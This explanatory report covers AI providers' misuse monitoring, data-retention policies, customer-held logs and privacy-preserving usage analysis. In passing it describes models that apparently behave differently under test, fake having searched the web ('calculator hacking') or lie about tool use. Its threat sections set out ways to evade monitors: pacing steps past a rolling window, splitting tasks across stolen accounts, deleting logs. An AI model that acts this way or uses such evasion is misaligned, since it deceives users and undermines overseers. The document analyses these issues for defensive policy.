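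Competition law generally allows companies to exchange technical data about attacks. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and the 2015 Act added an explicit exemption. The risk rises if competitors exchange prices or customer lists, or if they agree on which customers to refuse, since such an agreement can amount to an illegal boycott.

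Distillation is an awkward case because the suspected abuser is often a competitor. If the largest American developers jointly decided to cut off a small AI company, they might be defending themselves against theft or keeping a rival out of the market. It is safer for each company to receive the indicators and then decide separately, on its own evidence.

#### Can a banned user find out?

OpenAI's privacy policy for most of the world lets the company share personal data, including records of how someone uses its products, with authorities, other companies in the industry and other third parties, as long as this is legal. The clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms, contains no promise to tell users when their data is shared. Successfully appealing a ban by OpenAI doesn't oblige another company to give the user an account.

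People in the EU can ask a provider what data it holds about them and who received it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the provider must normally name the actual recipients. If the provider corrects or erases the data, it must normally tell those recipients too. The court also ruled that year that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same logic, a provider whose software flags a user might be held responsible for a ban that another company imposes mainly because of the flag.

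These rights have gaps. A provider can withhold details that would help an abuser or compromise an investigation, and a small company that loses its account can't use the GDPR. Users also have to suspect that their records were shared before they would think to use these rights. Someone who loses accounts with two providers in a week may have been the subject of a tip, or may have used the same suspicious network for both accounts. The notices they receive are unlikely to make clear which happened.

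## Can misuse be detected without the provider holding the data?

A bank that wants its lawyers to use Claude may be unable to let Anthropic keep their questions, because it has promised clients that no outsider will read them. Under zero data retention, Anthropic deletes each question once Claude has answered it, so it can't compare that question with the next one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed customer-held monitoring to address this. The customer stores the log or holds the key to it, and the provider's software searches the log for signs of misuse.

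The provider still has the text briefly, since a model has to process a question to answer it. The dispute is about what happens to the text afterwards.

### From compulsory retention to customer-held logs

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Fable 5. The rule covers what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models (Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar or greater capability) on every cloud platform that offers them. It overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers who wanted to keep zero retention had to stay with older models.

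Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion only by analyzing many requests together. By default, no employee could read the conversations it retained, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one for a specific reason, such as an automated flag. Each access went into a record that the reviewers couldn't alter. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

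This didn't satisfy everyone. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. It kept selling the model to its customers, according to Free Press Journal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions (*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*). The foundation says it requires zero-retention agreements from the providers it tests. If its questions leaked into training data, a high score might show only that a model had seen the answers.

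Companies in regulated industries mostly accepted the security argument, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. But if Anthropic held their data, they had to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read legal advice, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. They were willing to have flagged conversations reviewed, as long as their own staff did it.

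Anthropic had written in an August risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would find patterns across requests while preserving zero retention. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Microsoft was among the early testers, and The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to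 keep zero data retention*.

News of a change at Anthropic leaked the next day. On 1 September, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers in financial services, healthcare, law, the public sector and other fields. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

Temporary zero retention is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement that retention was essential. Anthropic may consider the eligible companies low-risk, or losing them may have cost more than it expected.

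OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September, and its developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing among the options for approved customers. Anthropic is still releasing its system in phases. It extended temporary zero retention to Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November, according to its *Covered Models*. The offer covers customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic can withdraw it. Companies can apply for the permanent system through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but applying doesn't guarantee access.

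### The path of a lawyer's question

Suppose a lawyer at the bank asks Claude about a contract, and the bank uses every option in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The log of the exchange goes into the bank's own storage account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the bank's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these logs for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If it finds something, it alerts the bank's security team, who read the conversation and decide what to do.

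The bank has to separately choose its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. If it chose only the storage, Anthropic's employees might still review flagged conversations.

Private Safety Processing works similarly, except that OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Only the customer receives the full alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

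| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Anthropic or the cloud platform | customer's cloud account | storage the customer controls |
| Alert | Anthropic | customer | customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |
| Reader of flagged text | approved Anthropic reviewers | customer's staff | customer's staff |

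To show on appeal that a "severe cyber" alert was a mistake, a law firm might have to give OpenAI the confidential documents it used zero retention to protect. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an appeal process.

It is also unclear where the analysis runs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests it runs on the customer's side. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank keeps the data while "Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic also warns customers about egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, so at least some of the text may leave the customer's account.

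Wherever the software runs, it has to decrypt the log to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that keeping employees away from data is different from keeping the company's systems away from it.

In OpenAI's existing key-management service, the master key stays in the customer's account at a cloud company, and the customer gives OpenAI limited permission to use it. OpenAI says that if the customer later abandons the key, the data it protected becomes permanently inaccessible. If Private Safety Processing handles keys the same way, customers could abandon a key to protect legitimate secrets or to destroy evidence of misuse.

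### Five settings at OpenAI

OpenAI's documentation lists five arrangements with similar names but quite different consequences.

| Setting | Content kept for abuse monitoring | Can OpenAI's staff review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | none | no |
| Zero Data Retention | none | no |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | in storage the customer controls | no |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | encrypted, on OpenAI's infrastructure | only if the law requires it |
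| Safety Retention | flagged content, held by OpenAI | yes |

Every row has an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images. Zero Data Retention also stops OpenAI from saving responses for later use, whereas Modified Abuse Monitoring lets the customer use features that store data.

Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps some content, including flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Staff normally can't read this content, which makes the arrangement easy to mistake for zero retention. In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to content on its infrastructure. Its documentation describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted, but that description doesn't specify who holds the keys.

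OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer and impose Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. The condition about severe risks applies to Safety Retention, but the documentation sets no such condition for Private Retention. A company that promises its own clients zero retention therefore depends on OpenAI not using this power.

### Proof from the hardware

Confidential computing lets a program read data without letting the people who run the machine see it. The processor runs the program in a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts the program's memory. Even an administrator with full control of the server can't read the data inside, as ksayid explains in *How Confidential Computing Works*.

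The bank also needs to know which program is in the enclave. Remote attestation provides evidence of this before the bank releases the key to its logs:

1. The bank sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
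4. The bank checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches the program it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the bank encrypts its log key with the enclave's public key, so that only that enclave can open it.

If someone replaced the program with one that also copied conversations to an engineer, the hash would change and the bank would withhold the key. The bank therefore no longer has to rely only on promises about employees' conduct. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such technology offers stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, but neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions confidential computing.

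Attestation lets a customer check which program is running, but not what that program does. Someone still has to read the code, and providers have good reason to keep their detectors secret from attackers. An independent auditor could inspect a detector and publish its hash, so that each customer could check that the audited version was running. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when DeepLearning.AI compared them.

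An auditor would also need to examine what the alerts can reveal, which depends on the detection code as well as the size of the alerts. Suppose an alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels. With 100 possible alerts, each carries at most log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of information, far too little to contain a contract. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether the bank is discussing a takeover of a particular company, if someone writes a detector to look for that.

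Updates make auditing harder. A provider may want to change its detector as soon as it discovers a new jailbreak, and every change produces a new hash. The bank can wait for an auditor to approve the new version, while the old one may miss the jailbreak, or accept updates automatically and lose much of the benefit of attestation. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

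The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. A bank that uses confidential computing still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls physical access to the server.

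Enclaves don't hide when a request arrives or who pays for it. OpenPCC, a proposed standard presented on the Cloud Security Alliance website, adds anonymity to prevent anyone from identifying users through timing, payments or other metadata. This would protect users well, but it would remove the information that providers use to link accounts.

### Four tests of the designs

Neither announcement includes detection rates, so we can't compare how well the two systems work. But customer-held monitoring is much better suited to detecting some kinds of misuse than others.

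#### An employee misuses the company's account

Suppose a bank employee uses Claude over several weeks to plan a break-in at another company. Both designs could catch this, because the requests are in one customer's log and the software can read them together. The bank can also investigate more easily than the provider, because it knows whether the employee works in security testing and whether a manager approved the project.

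The employee might escape detection by working slowly. If the software checks the last 30 days of activity and the employee completes one step every 12 days, each check covers at most three steps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its rolling window. DeepLearning.AI reports that the 30-day requirement will remain, but The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies.

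The bank also has to act on the alert. It may be reluctant if the employee is a senior executive or if reporting the matter would embarrass the company.

#### The customer is the attacker

Customer-held monitoring is weakest when the whole company is dishonest, because the attacker then holds the evidence and receives the alerts. The company could ignore the alerts, delete the log, or change its methods after learning from the alerts which activity was detected.

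As described, OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI also receives the category and severity and can suspend the account without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether Anthropic also gets a copy. Without one, Anthropic would have to rely on its real-time classifiers, metadata and checks on customers before they join.

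Those checks may prevent much of the misuse. A reseller with thousands of fraudulent accounts would probably struggle to pass as an eligible enterprise, but a real company with a good reputation and bad intentions is harder to screen out.

A provider could make tampering easier to detect by saving a hash of each exchange as it happens. If the customer later altered or deleted the stored copy, the hashes would no longer match. The check would also help with appeals by showing whether a customer had sent OpenAI the real conversation or an edited one. Neither company mentioned such a check when it announced its system.

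#### Someone steals a key

A thief who uses a bank's API key leaves traces in the bank's own log, and the bank has a strong reason to look for them. Its security team can quickly check whether an unfamiliar server belongs to the bank, then cancel the key. Anthropic includes stolen credentials among the things its software looks for. The extortion group described earlier used a company's key for about three weeks, and a prompt alert to the company could have ended the misuse much sooner.

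This depends on someone reading the alert promptly. If it arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the thief can continue all weekend. OpenAI could suspend the account in the meantime if the alert is severe, but that might also stop the bank's legitimate work.

The thief may also be able to tamper with the log. An API key for a model normally gives no access to the customer's storage, but customers who use Claude through a cloud platform may rely on cloud credentials that also control other services. If those credentials include permission to delete the log, the thief could use the model and then erase the record of that use.

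#### One campaign uses many customers' accounts

Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from ten companies and splits a job of 30 tasks equally among them. If each company's log is monitored separately and an alert requires five related tasks, there will be no alert, because each log contains only three. A provider that held all the logs could compare them and connect all 30 tasks.

Even if every company's monitor raised an alert, OpenAI might not notice the connection. Suppose it normally receives about 400 mild alerts about network intrusion a day. If they arrive independently, the daily count typically varies by about √400 = 20, so ten more wouldn't stand out. If it normally received four, an extra ten would be obvious, but OpenAI would still have only the alerts' categories and severities to link them.

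Besides a category, each customer could send a central index the embeddings of its requests without the text. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues uses embeddings to group related requests. But researchers have shown that software can often reconstruct short texts from embeddings, so sharing them would sacrifice much of the privacy the design is meant to protect. An enclave could compare several customers' logs without showing them to anyone, if they all agreed to give it their keys.

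Both companies cite misuse across accounts as a reason for monitoring, but neither says in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' logs. Metadata can still help a provider detect misuse. Khilar's timing method, for example, doesn't need the text of any request, so a provider could use it against distillation even if customers held the logs. But an attacker who sends a few requests through each of ten established companies would leave much weaker traces.

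### Who pays and who is left out

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store their own logs pay their cloud company. A company that logs a billion tokens a day produces about four gigabytes of text daily, or 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs only a few dollars a month to store at typical prices. If the software copied the whole 30-day log out of the cloud every day, at nine cents per gigabyte, the transfers would cost about $320 a month.

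Staff are much more expensive. Suppose the software wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each month and each alert takes an hour to review. A bank with 50,000 employees would need 50 hours a month to review false alarms, which a security department can manage. A clinic with 40 employees would get a false alarm about once every two years, and probably wouldn't have anyone who knew how to handle it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's argument that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it.

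When the customer does the review, the provider also learns less about its detector's mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers could compare cases from many companies to find out which alerts were wrong. A bank sees only its own alerts, and unless it reports the outcome, Anthropic won't know whether its detector flagged a criminal or an innocent lawyer.

Legal responsibility also shifts towards the customer. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. A company that ignores a clear alert may also find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the misuse.

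A provider that is sued may still have to produce logs that its customers hold. In American civil cases, a party must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control". A customer could argue that OpenAI doesn't control a log on the customer's servers, while the other side could reply that OpenAI's software reads it every day. Neither company had addressed this question when DeepLearning.AI compared the designs. The alerts are a separate record, and a list of a bank's severe cyber alerts could be damaging even without the conversations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps the alerts.

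Consumers get none of these protections. OpenAI's system doesn't cover its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, and Anthropic already retained conversations on its consumer plans before June. A solo lawyer on a paid personal plan may have the same duty of confidentiality as a lawyer at the bank, but can't keep the logs or choose who reads a flagged conversation.

Smaller developers may also be left out, because OpenAI requires approval and customers have to set up their own storage. Anthropic's temporary offer may not help the travel company, since a booking assistant for the public isn't an internal application. Anthropic also lets certain products extend zero retention to their own eligible business customers, but travellers aren't business customers.

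## Can usage be studied in aggregate without people reading conversations?

To stop an abuser, a provider eventually has to identify an account, but many questions about usage don't concern individuals, such as what share of users ask for medical advice or whether a new feature has attracted an unexpected kind of spam. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have tried to answer such questions by having AI models read the conversations and report only totals and general descriptions. The provider still has to hold the conversations, but its researchers don't need to see them.

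### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built for this purpose, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose a nurse asks Claude to shorten a CV for a job at a named hospital. Clio handles the conversation in five steps:

1. A small model answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so it might write "The user asked for help shortening a CV for a nursing job."
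2. Software turns this summary into an embedding and groups it with similar ones. It uses k-means, a method that spreads a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest centre.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, compares them with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. It also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, where "Revise healthcare CVs" might come under "Job applications".
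5. Another model rates each description from 1 (identifies one person or a few) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes the descriptions that fail.

An analyst then sees the clusters' titles, descriptions and sizes. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so studying millions is affordable.

#### Accuracy

To test Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 of them, in 15 languages and on 20 broad topics. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude being evasive when it wrote the harmful examples, which made them worse test material. That may be right, but harmful conversations are the ones a safety team most needs Clio to sort correctly.

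Checking a system designed to spare people from reading conversations still requires someone to read a few of them. Anthropic's staff read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

Ordinary users of Clio can't make such checks. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which describes a pilot with outside researchers, acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

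Clio also tends to exaggerate problems. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a problem in all of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example in which a cluster's description called ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

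#### Private details

The privacy evaluation used the same 1-to-5 scale on 5,000 real conversations. A score of 1 or 2 meant that the text could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. An automated rater gave those scores to about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4.

These figures depend on the rater, which is also a model. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. A name is easier to spot than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

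### Clio as a safety tool

Anthropic has also used Clio to find abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster contained accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

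Clio is useful when a provider doesn't yet know what to look for. Anthropic ran it after releasing its computer use feature, and on conversations about politics in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

Anthropic also looked for mistakes in its safety classifiers by comparing how often they flagged conversations in each cluster with how worrying Claude judged those conversations to be. The two broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The clusters where they differed showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

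#### From a cluster to an account

These investigations could lead to bans only because Anthropic keeps the link between each result and its account when it uses Clio for safety work. It also turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. The privacy results above therefore don't apply to these runs.

Anthropic's own rules replace the missing protections. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and the usual limits on who may open flagged conversations still apply. The company doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone. Safety runs include some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero retention. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells customers that the safety version is separate and that its results can be traced back to accounts.

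The separation isn't complete, because Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team when a research run reveals violations. The results contain no names, but they could lead to an investigation that identifies people.

### Fixed categories and redaction

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, analysed about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service between May 2024 and June 2025. An automated tool first removed personal details, and then AI classifiers sorted the messages. No one on the research team saw what users had written, according to Harvard's summary. The research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI lists WildChat as the dataset the researchers checked the classifiers against.

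The study also linked usage to education and employment. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups. They found that 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree concerned work, compared with 46% for those with one.

OpenAI's classifiers choose from fixed lists of labels, whereas Clio's models write their own descriptions. A label such as "health advice" can't repeat a sentence from someone's conversation, but a fixed list can't reveal uses that nobody thought to include, and finding those is Clio's main purpose.

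Redaction works best on details with a regular form. A simple rule can find most email addresses and phone numbers, and a language model can also recognise many names. Neither reliably detects facts that are harmless on their own but identify someone when combined. If a user writes "I'm the only vet on the island and I've started drinking at work", there is no name to remove, but everyone on the island could identify the writer. Deleting every such fact would remove the risk, but it would also remove much of what a researcher wanted to study.

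### Attempts to make the systems leak

Whether a published description leaks personal details depends heavily on how the system writes it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When cluster descriptions quoted examples, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Dropping clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and redacting the rest stopped all the measured leaks but left only 32 of the original 54 clusters. The test favored the redaction rules, which included patterns written to match the planted strings. Mehta notes that such rules would miss a description like "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup".

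Clio's models are not supposed to quote anyone, so Clio needs a harder privacy test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented patients' conversations, one at a time, into 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker then tried to learn the patient's disease from Clio's descriptions.

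When Claude models ran Clio, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known facts alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease, answered for 17% of patients and was right every time.

Redaction was one of the weak points. The Claude model that summarised the conversations was told to omit personal information, but it left the patient's gender in 53% of summaries and the disease in 49%. Across four families of models, the final audit passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, often because they contained no names and the medical details seemed generic.

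The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers it gave were still correct.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers the attack impractical. It doesn't reveal which dates a study covers until afterwards, it samples randomly from a huge amount of traffic, and its staff review the descriptions before publishing them. It also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the data from the 2026 pilot. In two weeks, they couldn't identify any users, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

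Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. They have a stake in the argument, since one of them, Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop two of the alternatives described below. But sampling is a strong defence even against someone who knows the design. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation still has only a 0.1% chance of being included. The attack is therefore a poor way to target a particular person, though it shows that Clio's safeguards can all fail at once.

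### A mathematical limit on leaks

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record, whatever an attacker already knows. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ,

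and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. The other number, δ, allows for a very small chance of exceeding that limit.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of users in each cluster, and each user adds at most one to one count. It can achieve an ε of 0.1 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of

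√2 / 0.1 ≈ 14.

A cluster of 1,000 users might appear as 988 or 1,015, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A cluster of five might appear as 21 or −9, and so might an empty one. If the provider publishes only clusters whose noisy count is above 50, the cluster of 1,000 will practically always appear. The cluster of five will appear about 0.6% of the time, and an empty cluster about 0.3% of the time. If the cluster of five does appear, a reader can't be confident that anyone is in it.

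Adding noise to the counts also prevents a leak that minimum sizes don't. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out by subtraction that it contains one conversation. Noise makes that subtraction unreliable.

#### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Clio's approach to satisfy this definition. It adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed vocabulary for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the final description receives only the keywords with the highest noisy totals.

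Clio's privacy protection depends on its models following instructions, but Urania's guarantee holds even if a model fails to follow them or a user plants commands in a conversation. This is because the model that writes the description never receives the conversation or a summary of it.

Protecting privacy this way can severely reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The overlap was 0.907 without noise, 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strictest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict, because its privacy parameters add up to about 5, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 150.

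The descriptions also became vaguer. The simplified Clio put a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions 62–70% of the time, which is a reason to doubt the judge. The researchers suspect people would notice the lost detail.

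Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation rather than everything a person has written. If someone discusses the same illness in 20 conversations, an ε of 0.1 for each adds up to 2, and the limit rises from a factor of 1.1 to about 7.4.

In practice, Urania seems to leak less than Clio. Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in a dataset of 100, and scored an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs on each system, chance could explain that difference. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues gives clearer evidence. When the cautious attacker named a disease, it was always right against Clio but right only 48% of the time against Urania with ε set to 25, which is very weak privacy. With ε at 50, it was right 65% of the time.

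#### Larger datasets

Strong privacy is much easier to achieve with more data, because the noise needed for a count stays the same however many people it covers. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, without looking at any images or individual prompts. They kept the total ε for all their published statistics to 0.04 or less, far stricter than anything in the original tests, and still got roughly 800 clusters. This shows that broad questions about a popular service can be answered with strong privacy, but not how many rarer uses the method missed.

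### Why small groups disappear

The limit that stops a reader from learning that a particular patient is in a cluster also protects criminals. In the example with an ε of 0.1 and a threshold of 50, a network of 40 accounts would have an 18% chance of appearing, and five people working on a weapon would almost certainly stay hidden. Sampling makes detection even harder, because a one-in-100 sample would include only about ten conversations from a campaign of 1,000.

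The distillation campaigns of February 2026 used 24,000 accounts, enough to show up clearly despite the noise if their requests landed in the same clusters. But Urania might describe those clusters only as "software development", because its fixed vocabulary doesn't include the odd template that the accounts share.

Clio has a milder version of the same problem. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because knowing it could help abusers work out how small a coordinated campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster.

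Better methods can recover some of the lost detail. The privacy threshold removes rare categories, so the system in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has a model suggest likely categories from general knowledge, sorts the conversations into them, and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, it answered factual questions about the data correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. A provider could use this approach to include "nerve agents" as a category even if hardly anyone had asked about them, but the noise would still hide whether the true count was zero or five.

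A provider that wants to find small groups therefore has to search its records without this protection, as Anthropic does in its safety runs. An investigator tracing a suspicious cluster would also have to go back to the original logs, because Urania never releases which conversations belong to which cluster. Doing so would break the guarantee.

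## Could monitoring data serve safety oversight without becoming surveillance?

Providers keep usage records mainly to check on their users, but outsiders could use the same records to check on the providers. Overseers such as regulators, independent assessors or academics would want to know how common each kind of misuse is, how often the safeguards stop it, and whether the models themselves misbehave, for example by deceiving users or ignoring instructions. The evidence is in conversations that people expected to stay private, even though none of these questions is about a particular person.

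### What tests before release leave open

Before releasing a model, developers test it with difficult and hostile prompts to see how it fails. The results show what the model can do wrong, but not how often it will do so for ordinary users. A model that fails on 10% of the hardest prompts could fail ten times a day or ten thousand times, depending on how many people send such prompts. No test of the model can reveal how often people attempt misuse, because that depends on the people using it.

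Models can also recognise many tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from tests or from real use. For each kind of test, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations, and it mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during a test than in real use.

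Some failures appear only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from those failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the finished model can come too late, because a model may do harm inside the company developing it long before release.

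### Studies of models in real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast a new model's behaviour from conversations with an older one. They cut off each ChatGPT conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast, which OpenAI could compare with real traffic after the release.

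The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

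To protect users, software removed identifying details before the analysis, and the paper reports only totals. The conversations came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study left out business customers and all API traffic, so its rates may not hold for the travel company's booking assistant or a bank's internal tools. The study could also easily miss rare disasters. A random sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

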